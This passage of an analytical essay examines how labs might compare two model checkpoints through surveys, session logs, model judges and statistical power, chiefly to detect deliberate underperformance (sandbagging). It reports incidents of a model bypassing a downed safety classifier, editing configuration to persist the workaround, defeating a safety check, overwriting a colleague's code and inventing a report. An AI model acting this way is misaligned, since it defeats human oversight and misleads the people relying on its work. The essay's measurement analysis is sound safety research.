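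Neither of Anthropic's 2026 surveys compared two models, but their results have been used to do so. In the LessWrong discussion of *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a commenter compares the 4x for Mythos Preview with the mean of 2.52x for Opus 4.6 and concludes that Mythos is 59% better for productivity. Dividing the median from the March poll by the median from the Opus 4.6 survey would make it 100% better. Both calculations compare different groups of people, one with only 16 members, so some of the difference may reflect who answered.

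The two models may also have had different users. If most people who write training code choose checkpoint A and most people who plan experiments choose B, the reported uplift could differ because the work differs, even if everyone reports their uplift perfectly.

| Type of work | Share of A's users | Share of B's users | Uplift with A | Uplift with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing training code | 80% | 20% | 3.0x | 3.3x |
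| Planning experiments | 20% | 80% | 1.2x | 1.4x |
| Average in the survey | | | 2.6x | 1.8x |

B is better for both kinds of work, but A scores much higher in the survey because more of its users do work that AI speeds up. Anthropic's 2025 study suggests that speedups do vary by type of work, since its respondents reported the smallest productivity gains for design and planning. A lab can correct for this by comparing the models within each type of work, if enough people have used each model for that type.

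People may overrate a new model because they try it on problems that defeated the old one and remember the successes, or underrate it because they haven't yet learned how to use it. METR recommends that Anthropic describe what access its respondents had to the model and for how long. Estimates of how much more a model could do with better tools are especially doubtful when they come from people who haven't spent much time with it.

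Benchmark scores can influence the survey too. If researchers know that A passed more of the internal tests, they may blame their own prompts when A fails and blame the model when B fails. The lab might then treat the survey as independent evidence that A is better, even though the benchmark scores partly shaped the answers.

Overestimating the uplift from two models by the same proportion doesn't change their ranking. If researchers overestimate both by 40%, true values of 2.0x and 2.4x become 2.8x and 3.4x, and the second model is still about 20% ahead. A bias that favours one model is more serious because it can change the ranking. Developers in METR's 2025 trial may have mistaken easier work for faster work, so a checkpoint that is pleasant to work with could rank higher in a survey than in a trial.

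METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers between February and April 2026 about how they use AI tools at work. A sample of that size reduces the influence of a few unusual answers, but it does not remove a bias that most respondents share. If most people mistake reduced effort for saved time, even a larger survey would overestimate the time saved.

Researchers also find it hard to rate a model against what it could have done. If B returns training code that runs 10% faster and reports that it found nothing more to improve, the researcher has still saved an afternoon and may give B a good rating, even if B could have made the code faster still. Chan and colleagues recommend staff surveys, as well as tests and trials, for comparing safety and capability research. But a low rating for B's capability work would be little evidence that B was holding back unless A's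 rating was higher, since AI may be worse at capability work in general.

### What researchers notice

Researchers do notice behavior that no benchmark was designed to record. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes several examples from staff use of Mythos Preview that Anthropic included in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7. In one session, the safety classifier that approves routine actions was down, and Mythos tried roughly 25 techniques for running commands anyway over about 70 exchanges. It finally tried to edit the user's configuration files, which would have let the workaround persist into later sessions. In another session, it tried to overwrite a colleague's shared code without being asked. After a safety check blocked it three times, it wrote a command specifically to defeat the check, and the user caught it.

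Other failures were less dramatic but would waste a researcher's time. Mythos repeatedly presented guesses as verified facts, restored content the user had rejected, and invented an elaborate report after a tool returned nothing. On a benchmark, an agent has no colleague whose code it could overwrite, and a guess presented as fact doesn't lower the score if the final answer happens to be right. A researcher who has been misled twice starts checking all of the model's work, which makes the model less useful even if its success rate stays the same.

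Only experienced users can see some of these failures. A security engineer whom Anthropic interviewed in 2025 described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", the kind of thing a talented junior engineer might suggest. Someone newer to the field might have accepted it and rated the model highly. So ten careful reports from senior researchers could be more useful to a lab than a hundred speedup multipliers.

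Staff can also judge kinds of work that are hard to turn into a test. The same system card included an extended survey about Mythos. By Mowshowitz's account, respondents gave it roughly even odds of completing ambiguous week-long tasks and thought it would probably manage well-specified ones, but most did not expect it to become able to fully replace an entry-level researcher. These answers are opinions, but they give a research team a better idea of what to delegate than a single multiplier does.

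### A better survey

A lab could keep the benefit of researchers' experience and remove much of the guesswork by showing them two attempts at the same task. It would save the state of the code when a real task comes up, let A and B each work from that point, and remove the models' names from the results. A researcher who knows the project would then see both results in random order and answer a few questions:

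- Which result would you rather continue from?
- How many minutes of work does each need before you would accept it?
- How likely is it, from 0 to 100%, that each contains a serious mistake you haven't found?
- What went wrong, if anything?

Researchers don't have to imagine a week without AI to answer these questions. They can't tell from the wording which model the lab hopes will win, and because the same researcher judges both results, differences in how generously people rate matter less. METR recommends that Anthropic use more neutral wording in its surveys on replacing researchers, and either add an option as low as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or let people enter any percentage.

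Estimates in minutes are also easier to check than multipliers, because the lab could time the repairs on a few of the tasks and compare. If researchers expected 20 minutes of repairs and needed 40 for both models, the ranking would stay the same. If they were right about model A and badly wrong about model B, the lab should rely on measured times.

Some of the pairs should secretly contain two attempts by the same model. Researchers will often prefer one attempt even in these pairs, because it may be much better by luck. The strength of these preferences shows how large a difference to expect from luck alone.

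If the two models were equally good, there would be about a 4% chance that one of them would win 27 or more of the 40 pairs. This assumes the judgements are independent. If one researcher judges half the pairs and likes B's style, the result reflects that researcher's taste more than the models' quality, so the lab should spread the pairs across many people.

This method takes much more time and computing than a questionnaire. If checking takes 45 minutes for A's work and 15 for B's, as in the first section's example, 40 pairs take 40 hours of researchers' time, and the lab has to run every task twice. The method is also better suited to tasks that a model can finish without help. In a long session, a researcher's second instruction depends on how the model handled the first, so sessions with A and B soon become different pieces of work. For long sessions, the lab could instead assign a model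 at random and ask the researcher to rate the session as soon as it ends, while they still remember where they had to step in.

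## What do the logs of everyday research work show?

Rating every session takes researchers' time and depends on their cooperation. Labs also have transcripts of each session, which the software that runs their coding agents saves without any effort from staff. Anthropic and OpenAI have both calculated success rates from such transcripts. The transcripts cover real work, and far more of it than any trial, but nobody assigned the tasks at random or wrote an answer key for them.

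### One session in the log

Suppose a researcher finds that a training run crashed overnight. She opens a session with checkpoint B, pastes in the error messages and asks for the cause. B reads the run's records and blames a faulty machine, but she points out that three other machines failed in the same way. B then tests one setting after another, finds that a new version of a library uses too much memory, and changes a line of code. The run restarts, and she closes the session.

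The transcript holds what the researcher typed, the commands B ran and what they returned. A second model reads it and estimates that a skilled person would have needed three hours. It judges that B succeeded, since the run restarted, and counts one intervention, when the researcher corrected the diagnosis. The lab pools the session with others of similar difficulty from the same month and calculates the share that succeeded.

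All of these judgements could be wrong. The three hours is a guess, because nobody did the job by hand. The run may crash again the next day, after the transcript ends. The remark about the other machines may have corrected a mistake by B, or supplied a fact that the researcher should have mentioned at the start. Random errors mostly cancel out over thousands of sessions, but errors that depend on which model did the work don't, and they could rank the wrong checkpoint higher.

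### What counts as success

Anthropic sorts sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, into four tiers: trivial tasks, routine tasks, substantial tasks and open-ended problems. In the open-ended tier, the engineer has no clear specification and isn't sure what the answer will look like. A Claude model judges each session and counts it as successful only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. The published chart covers six model versions, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.7. Mythos Preview appears twice, with one result from when only insiders had access and another from after its release. The first is a rare public measurement of an unreleased model's work inside a lab.

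On open-ended problems, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. In Anthropic's example, which resembles the session above on a larger scale, a routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the machines. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to a single debugging flag, reproduced them and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days.

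OpenAI uses an agent to sort its researchers' tasks by how long they would take a person. The company includes only tasks whose outcomes it can establish. This makes judgments of success depend less on a model's opinion, but it probably excludes much of the work of choosing ideas, because nobody can tell within a month whether a choice was right. Success rates generally rose in several time groups between January and July 2026. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one intervention.

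Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI says that results "generally" improved, so some groups of tasks may not have, and its researchers were also delegating more complex work during those months. A flat line could mean that the models didn't improve, or that they improved while the tasks within a group became harder in ways that the time estimate missed. The published rates can't settle the disagreement, because the tasks changed along with the models.

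OpenAI's figure also allows a rough estimate of how often agents need help. If each hour's worth of human work carries the same chance of an intervention, and no more than half of successful six-hour tasks are finished without one, that chance is at least 11% an hour. At that rate, at most 16% of successful two-day tasks would need no help. So a modest difference between two checkpoints in how often they go wrong could matter a great deal on long tasks.

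The two companies' success rates are not comparable, because they use different rules. Here are 100 invented sessions:

| How the session ended | Sessions |
|---|---|
| The agent succeeded without help | 25 |
| The agent succeeded after the user stepped in | 35 |
| The agent failed | 20 |
| The outcome was unclear | 20 |

Under Anthropic's rule, 25 of the 100 sessions count as successes, assuming unclear outcomes do not. OpenAI's rule excludes unclear outcomes and counts successes that needed help, which gives 60 out of 80, or 75%.

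Excluding unclear outcomes can also favour a model whose failures are harder to detect. Suppose A and B each succeed in 60 sessions out of 100. A's 40 failures are all obvious, but 20 of B's end with a confident but vague report, so the classifier can't tell what happened. With those sessions excluded, B's success rate is 75% and A's is 60%, although they succeeded equally often. A lab should therefore report each model's share of unclear sessions alongside its success rate.

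A low intervention rate is hard to interpret too. Anthropic says that the rate at which its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude has fallen steadily for a year, even on the most complex tasks, and takes this as evidence that the code works. But people may also be watching less closely. A researcher who can follow each step of one agent's work may notice a mistake only at the end, or not at all, when running six. At OpenAI, a growing number of researchers run four or more agents at once. To separate the two explanations, a lab could check whether code from sessions without interventions now needs more repairs in the weeks after it is written than such code used to.

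### When the better model has the lower success rate

Researchers tend to give their hardest problems to the model they trust most, and every model fails more often on hard problems. Anthropic's Economic Index report, which studies how people use Claude, found that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer. So if the lab's staff use A mostly for routine work and B mostly for open-ended problems, B can have the worse record even if it is the better model.

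| | A's sessions | A's successes | B's sessions | B's successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 80 | 72 (90%) | 20 | 19 (95%) |
| Open-ended | 20 | 10 (50%) | 80 | 48 (60%) |
| All | 100 | 82 (82%) | 100 | 67 (67%) |

B does better in both tiers but is 15 points behind overall. If each model had done equal amounts of routine and open-ended work, A would have scored 70% and B about 78%.

Comparing the models within each tier, as Anthropic's chart makes possible, removes this error only if the judge assigns tiers by the same standard for both models. Suppose the judge estimates difficulty from the whole transcript. When B solves a hard problem quickly, the problem may look easy. If the judge relabels 20 of B's 48 open-ended successes as routine, B's success rate on open-ended problems drops to 28 of the remaining 60, or 47%. A now appears better at open-ended work, although neither model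 has done anything differently. The lab can reduce this problem by estimating difficulty from the researcher's first message, before the agent has done anything.

Problems within a tier also differ in difficulty. "Open-ended" covers both a puzzling crash and a question the team has failed to answer for a month, and B is likely to get more of the second kind. In the extreme case, researchers try A first and give B only the problems A couldn't solve. Suppose A solves 70 problems out of 100, and B solves 12 of the remaining 30. The logged success rates would be 70% for A and 40% for B. If B could also have solved 63 of the 70 problems A solved, its rate on the full set would have been 75%.

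The error can also favour a new model, because its first users may be enthusiasts who write good instructions and know which jobs suit an agent. Anthropic warns that changes in workload can cause short-term swings in its success rates. Workloads are most likely to change in the weeks after a new model arrives, which is also when a lab would want to compare it with the old one.

If the lab assigned each session to A or B at random, the logs would record an A/B comparison. The lab could keep the same judge and difficulty tiers, and any remaining difference in workload would be due to chance.

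### When the judge belongs to the family

In Anthropic's figures, a Claude model judges work by other Claude models. Judges make two kinds of mistake: they reject some successes and pass some failures. If *p* is the true success rate, *a* the share of successes that the judge passes, and *b* the share of failures that it passes, the reported rate is

$$q = ap + b(1-p)$$

A judge with the same error rates for both models narrows the gap between them but leaves their order unchanged, as long as it passes successes more often than failures. The order can change if the judge is more lenient towards one of them. Suppose A succeeds 70% of the time and B 66%, and the judge passes 95% of both models' successes. It passes 10% of A's failures but 25% of B's, because B's summaries sound like the ones the judge would write. The reported success rates are then 69.5% for A and 71.2% for B.

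Two checkpoints from the same training run belong to the same model family, so neither gains an obvious advantage when the judge is also from that family. But further training may have made one of them better at writing persuasive summaries, which would bias the judge toward it much as a family connection would. Using a judge from another company would remove the family connection, but that judge would still tend to favor confident summaries.

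The lab could have people check a few hundred transcripts from each model, without telling them which model produced which. It needs to measure the judge's errors separately for A and B, because a judge that agrees with people 90% of the time overall could still favour one model. Nobody could read all the transcripts. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic's system for monitoring agents for dangerous behaviour flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and sends about 50 of them to people. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the flagged share at one or two in every thousand. These figures imply 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people see about one in a million.

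Even an unbiased judge can only compare the result with the request. In the first section's example, B delivers only part of the speedup it could have found. The researcher still gets a faster program and doesn't complain, so the judge records a success without interventions.

### Counting code and hours

Measures of volume don't need a judge. Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code per contributor happened mostly within a few months. According to Kwa, output was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. This is probably an underestimate, because the company can't trace every line and the code not credited to Claude includes files that other software generated. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, but that includes scripts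 and experimental code.

Anthropic says that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and that staff have no obvious reason to inflate the count because it doesn't reward them for the number of lines they write. Many of its staff believe that Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and is now about as good, though not everyone agrees.

The amount of merged code also depends on the people and software that approve it. Human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic as the volume of code grew, and a Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes before they merge. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. If a lab introduced faster reviews in the same month as a new model, merged code would rise, and people might credit the new model.

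OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, mentioned earlier, measures how long agents run. With eight-hour workdays, it equals almost 25 hours of agent time per person per day, roughly the equivalent of one agent running around the clock for each researcher. Until June, agents' total running time was less than the total time people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

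These numbers show how heavily researchers rely on agents, but a higher number isn't always better. If A finishes a job in one hour and B needs two, B adds twice as many agent-hours for the same result. An agent that launches ten helpers to search for a bug adds more hours than one that finds it on the first guess. Raj also reports that Anthropic had 30,000 agents running at any moment in August, but for the same reason, they don't correspond to 30,000 extra researchers.

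OpenAI also found that researchers now post fewer requests for technical help in one of its main support channels, and it doesn't know of any other human-run channel that gets those requests instead. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting noticed falling attendance, and one stopped holding them. This evidence is hard to inflate because nobody was avoiding the channel to make an agent look good. But researchers may ask an agent first because it answers at once, even if a colleague would have given a better answer.

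### From lines of code to research output

Kwa's formula for researcher uplift, *M*^*β*, comes from a standard way of combining two kinds of input, which economists call Cobb-Douglas. If a researcher produces an amount of code *q*ₙ and an amount *q*ₒ of everything else, such as plans and analyses, total output is

$$Y = q_n^{\beta}\, q_o^{1-\beta}$$

where *β* is again the share of working time that coding took before AI. Multiply the code by *M*, leave everything else as it was, and output grows by *M*^*β*, which is 2.83 for eight times the code and a *β* of one half. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. The choice matters a lot: a *β* of 0.3 would give an uplift of 1.9, and 0.7 would give 4.3.

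The formula also makes an assumption about how far extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as planning and analysis. Kwa tests other assumptions by varying *σ*, the elasticity of substitution. The lower *σ* is, the less extra code helps without more planning and analysis to go with it.

| *σ* | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
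| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (the simple formula) | 8.0x | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift barely changes whether code is assumed to be of little use on its own or able to replace other work. If code is of little use on its own, researchers should be spending less time on it, so an eightfold rise in the amount of code means that AI has made coding extremely fast and freed a lot of time for other work. If code can replace other work, researchers should be spending most of their day on it, and a smaller speedup is enough to explain the same rise.

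This stability is partly luck. When *σ* moves away from 1, the logarithm of the uplift changes by approximately

$$\beta(1-\beta)\left[-\ln M + \frac{(\ln M)^2}{2}\right](\sigma - 1)$$

and the bracket is zero when *M* is *e*², or about 7.4, which happens to be close to 8. If Anthropic had merged 20 times as much code, *σ* would matter much more. The company could also narrow down *σ* by measuring how much of their time its researchers now spend coding, since the table gives very different shares.

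The calculation treats all code as equally easy to speed up. AI probably helps more with throwaway scripts than with code that controls an expensive training run, and when Kwa allows for that, his estimate drops to between 2.33 and 2.66.

Also correcting for wordier code, using the factor of 1.83 mentioned earlier, lowers the estimated uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08. That factor comes from only ten developers in METR's 2025 trial, and the ends of its confidence interval would give uplifts of about 2.6 and 1.8 in the simple formula. Kwa doubts that wordiness inflates the count by much more than a factor of two, because AI was already writing most of the code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and newer models don't seem much wordier. But he concedes that researchers who no longer have time to read their code may let it become bloated.

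A count of lines also doesn't measure how useful the new code is. Kwa's examples of barely useful code at METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one check. By contrast, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes at Anthropic in April 2026 that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do the same work.

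To get from uplift to research acceleration, Kwa borrows a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

$$\text{acceleration} = (\text{researcher uplift})^{0.55} \times (\text{growth in computing power})^{0.45}$$

If computing power stays the same, an uplift of 2.83 gives an acceleration of 1.77. With the wordiness correction in the simple formula, the acceleration would be about 1.5. Doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. Kwa can therefore believe that Anthropic's researchers were more than twice as productive and still accept the company's April statement that the acceleration from AI was well short of double.

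Kwa notes that his colleagues disagree, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. His own central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5, which would mean an acceleration of roughly 1.7.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR inspected Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would account for a speedup of about 1.8 times, very close to Kwa's figure. This is only a partial check on that figure, because Kwa compares the pace with a world without AI, while METR compares it with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when researchers already had some help from AI. METR also studied a later period, with better models.

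Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the company's redactions make METR's work harder to check but argues that the redacted details would help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

The rule of thumb is uncertain. In the same inspection, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Putting 12 into the formula gives an acceleration of 3.9, about twice what METR found. Either the formula gives labour too much weight or the staff overestimated their gains, and METR considered the staff's answers very weak evidence. Mowshowitz points out that Greenblatt himself had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this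 year.

### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, instead estimates how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. This measure, the R&D Automation Index, uses Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5, relabeled AL0 to AL5 for "automation level". The table applies the scale to the data-filtering project from the first section.

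| Level | What AI does | In the filtering project |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | The researcher writes the filter alone |
| AL1 | Helps occasionally | AI looks up a command |
| AL2 | Assists | AI drafts functions, and the researcher reviews every line |
| AL3 | Collaborates | AI writes most of the filter, while the researcher makes the decisions and joins the parts together |
| AL4 | Leads | The researcher asks for a filter that removes near-duplicates, corrects the course once and approves the result |
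| AL5 | Works autonomously | AI notices the duplicates, builds and tests a filter, and puts it into use |

Raj reports that 26% of Anthropic's AI research had reached AL4 in August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, so AL3 alone must account for about two-thirds. None of the work Anthropic measured was at AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that AL5 would require AI to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution without human involvement.

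The ratings come from internal work records, including Slack messages, and Claude did much of the rating. The scale is still subjective when a model applies it. According to Business Today, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that having AI evaluate work produced by AI carries risk. The records can also leave out human work. For example, a researcher may post that Claude built the filter overnight without mentioning the two days she spent working out what it should do. A rater who saw only that message would probably choose AL4.

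The set of tasks that counts as the lab's work can also change. Suppose a lab has 100 equally weighted research tasks and Claude leads 10 of them. Cheap agents then make it worthwhile to take on 40 small jobs that nobody would have done before, and Claude leads all of them. The share at AL4 rises from 10% to 36%, although people do just as much of the original work as before.

The index is still useful for tracking one lab over time. If Anthropic rates the same kinds of records in the same way each month, many of the errors will be similar from month to month, and a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large to dismiss as noise. Better models, better tools, new habits or more trust in agents may have caused the rise. The cause matters less than the size of the change to someone who wants to know how much of the work AI has taken over.

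A lab choosing between A and B needs to know whether a change in the index came from the model. If the lab adopts B in June and the index rises over the summer, B may be the cause, but researchers may also have received permission to let agents run longer without approval. The difference between AL3 and AL4 depends partly on how closely someone chooses to supervise, so the same model could rate higher with a relaxed team than with a cautious one. AL3 is also so broad that B could need half as many corrections as A on most of the lab's work without moving a single task to another level. An untested checkpoint has done none of the lab's work, so the index can't rate it.

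Shares of computing power are no better for this purpose. Raj reports that safety work received about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research in one week of July, and about 12% of the portion used for AI-driven research. These percentages depend on which projects people hand to agents and how many chips each project needs, and a capability project with a huge training run can outweigh dozens of small safety experiments. The higher share in AI-driven research therefore doesn't show that Claude is more willing or more able to do safety work.

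The scale could still help the lab choose between A and B if it were applied to individual tasks. The lab could assign tasks to the two models at random, hide which model did each one, and have people who know the work rate how much of it the model led. If B were then rated AL4 and A AL3 on similar tasks, that would be evidence about the models, as long as the lab checked that the finished work was equally good.

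## How large a shortfall would these measures notice?

A benchmark, trial, survey or log can reveal that checkpoint B is holding back only if the shortfall is large compared with the chance variation in results. Even two identical models rarely get the same score, because the selection of tasks and the outcome of each attempt vary by chance. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference between two models that a test of a given size will usually reveal.

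By convention, "usually" means 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power. "Reveal" means that the measured difference is larger than luck would produce in 95 out of 100 comparisons of equal models. To pass that threshold, the measured difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors, where a standard error is the typical size of the error in the measured difference. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, which makes the minimum detectable difference about 2.8 standard errors.

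### From 75 tasks to 10,000 sessions

Suppose the lab runs A and B once each on 75 pass-fail tasks, the number in MLE-bench, and each model passes about half. If all the results are independent, the standard error of the difference between their pass rates is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{75} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{75}} \approx 8.2 \text{ points}$$

and the minimum detectable difference is about 23 points. If B were exactly as able as A, it could deliberately fail nearly half of the tasks it would otherwise pass before the lab had an 80% chance of noticing. A shortfall of 10 points would show up as significant only 23% of the time.

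Logs contain far more attempts. With 10,000 sessions per model and the same success rate, the formula gives a minimum detectable difference of 2 points. But one researcher's sessions tend to succeed or fail together, because she works on the same project and writes her instructions in the same way. If 500 researchers contribute 20 sessions each, and the correlation between sessions by the same person is 0.1, the variance grows by a factor (the design effect) of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, and the minimum detectable difference rises to 3.4 points.

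The 0.1 is an assumption, and a lab would have to measure its own figure. The effect of grouping can vary widely between tests. In Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), accounting for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error on one reading test, a design effect of about 9, but added only 10% on another. Labs may also underestimate their errors for other reasons. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Solomon Messing that typical language model evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If so, the true minimum detectable differences are 1.7 to 2.5 times what those errors imply.

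Trials of real work are less sensitive than logs because they include fewer tasks. A trial comparing two models, with as many tasks as METR's 2025 trial (246) and the same amount of noise, would usually detect a difference in working time only if it was about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% difference would take roughly 1,300 tasks. The blind survey described earlier, in which researchers judge 40 pairs of results, would usually detect a preference for one model only if researchers truly preferred it in a little over 70% of pairs.

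### What repeated runs and matched tasks buy

The 23 points can come down without any new tasks. A and B attempted the same 75, so the lab can compare them task by task, which removes the effect of some tasks being harder than others. It can also run each task several times, so that one lucky attempt matters less. Miller combines both in one formula:

$$\delta = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K + \sigma_B^2/K}{n}}$$

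Here *n* is the number of tasks and *K* is the number of times each model attempts each task. The two *σ*² terms measure how much each model's results vary between attempts at the same task, and *ω*² measures how much the true gap between the models varies from task to task.

For the table, we assume that each model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the tasks, which makes each *σ*² equal to 1/6. We also assume that the two models' chances have a correlation of 0.8, since mostly the same tasks should be hard for checkpoints from the same training run. Together, these assumptions make *ω*² equal to 1/30.

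| Runs of each task per model | Comparing averages only | Comparing task by task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 points | 20 points |
| 4 | 16 points | 11 points |
| 10 | 14 points | 8 points |
| Unlimited | 13 points | 6 points |

Neither technique lowers the limit much alone. With single runs, luck within each attempt hides most of the benefit of matching, and without matching, the limit is still 13 points even with unlimited runs. Ten runs and matched tasks together lower it to 8 points, though B could still throw away about a sixth of its successes unnoticed. Ten runs per task by both models would take 1,500 attempts, or 36,000 GPU-hours at MLE-bench's 24 hours on one GPU per attempt. Getting below 6 points would also require more tasks.

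Miller's own example has 198 questions, and ten runs instead of one lower the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. (He says he assumes a correlation of 0.5, but his value for *ω*² matches a correlation of one third. With 0.5, the figures would be about 12.9 and 6.8.)

The gains also appear in real data. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared well over 100,000 pairs of models and found that when models are compared question by question, luck in the answers usually causes more noise than the choice of questions. In one case, Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint on 500 real software bugs. With one attempt per bug, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, which is not significant. Averaging each run's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5, which luck would hardly ever produce. This comparison is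 close to the lab's choice between A and B, except that averaging over checkpoints works only if neighbouring checkpoints behave alike.

On HumanEval, a test of 164 short programming problems, matching and averaging lowered the difference needed for statistical significance from 11 points to between 2 and 4. A true difference would have to be about 1.4 times that threshold to be detected 80% of the time. Wang's data come only from tests with right and wrong answers, so matching and averaging may help less in open-ended research.

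Wang also rejects the idea that a small test is good enough if its tasks are hard. Solving one open problem would be convincing evidence of ability, but most attempts fail, and a failure reveals almost nothing. This is a particular problem when looking for a model that holds back, because an honest model would usually fail too.

RE-Bench has only seven environments, so more runs soon stop helping. Suppose B's score minus A's score varies between environments with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the scale where the reference solution scores 1. With so few environments, the lab can't estimate that variation well, so the multiplier rises from 2.8 to about 3.4 and the minimum detectable difference is about 0.38. In the earlier example, B cut a program's running time by 10% when it could have cut it by 30%, which lowered its score in that environment by 0.28. Even if B held back by that much in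 all seven, the lab would have only about an even chance of noticing.

Enough repeated runs could prove that B scores lower than A in those seven environments, but not that B is worse at AI research in general, because B might have scored higher than A in seven other environments.

### No honest record to compare with

Suppose model B could pass 60% of the lab's tasks but has passed only 50% on every kind of work, at every checkpoint the lab has tested. If model A passes 50% because that is its limit, the two look equal. Testing them on more tasks would only make the lab more confident that B can pass only 50%, because the two models do perform equally. To detect the missing 10 points, the lab needs results from B when it wasn't holding back, and it has none.

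If B began holding back partway through training, its earlier checkpoints would provide such a record, and the lab might see B's scores drop. But B could have been improving at the same time. If its ability rose by 10 points while it began scoring 10 points below its ability, its scores would stay flat, and it would look to the lab as if training had stopped improving the model.

A shortfall confined to capability research is easier to see, because B's safety work is partial evidence of what B can do. But this check compares the gap between A and B on capability work with the gap on safety work, and both gaps have error. With 75 tasks of each kind, each run once per model, the minimum detectable difference rises from 23 points to 32. With 10,000 logged sessions per model, 6,000 on capability work and 4,000 on safety, it is 4 points, or 7 if sessions cluster by user as before.

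Finding such a gap wouldn't reveal its cause, since B may have had less useful training for capability work, possibly because the developer chose that. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement that it limited gains in certain research skills while training Claude Fable 5.2, including optimising programs for AI chips. In those areas the model performs at about the level of Opus 5.5. A lab that measured only the scores would see a model that was strong in general but oddly weak at speeding up AI development, and sandbagging would produce the same pattern.

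In November 2026, users accused Claude of deliberately spoiling machine-learning projects. One of them, according to KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026), compared a model that Claude had supervised for 24,000 training steps with one that Gemini Neon had trained for 4,000. An Anthropic employee replied that the company had not trained Claude to sabotage work, and that mistakes another agent can find are not sabotage. One project per model is too few to establish that Claude is generally worse at such work, let alone why. Breunig adds that a model's apology is not evidence of anything, so a confession from Claude wouldn't show that it had spoiled the work on purpose.

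In June 2026, Anthropic reduced Fable 5's effectiveness on requests aimed at frontier model development, in ways users could not see. This is the clearest known case of a hidden limit on capability research. A reader discovered it in the model's 319-page system card, not through measurement (Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*). Anthropic then agreed to make the limits visible (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). Because the developer imposed this shortfall, it is not evidence about whether a model would choose to hold back. Outsiders also had little time to detect it by testing before the policy changed.

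If B worked honestly until the lab adopted it and then began to hold back, the lab would have a good record to compare with. Detecting a sudden fall of 5 points would take about 1,600 sessions from before the fall and 1,600 from after it, or about 4,500 of each if sessions cluster by user. A lab that logs 2,500 sessions a week would have enough within two weeks of the fall. This assumes that the work stays the same, but researchers tend to delegate harder tasks as they come to trust a model. A slow decline would be harder to catch. If B declined by one point a month, the difference between neighbouring months would stay below the 2-point limit for comparisons with 10,000 sessions in each month.

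### Faults that went unnoticed for weeks

Companies have already had to detect models that became worse after release because of accidental faults. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults in the systems that run Claude. On 5 August 2025, an error began sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, which made the responses worse. Two more faults followed on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and the other could make the software exclude the most likely next word.

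On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made the first fault much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one request go to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected much more than others, because after one request went to the wrong server, follow-up requests usually did too.

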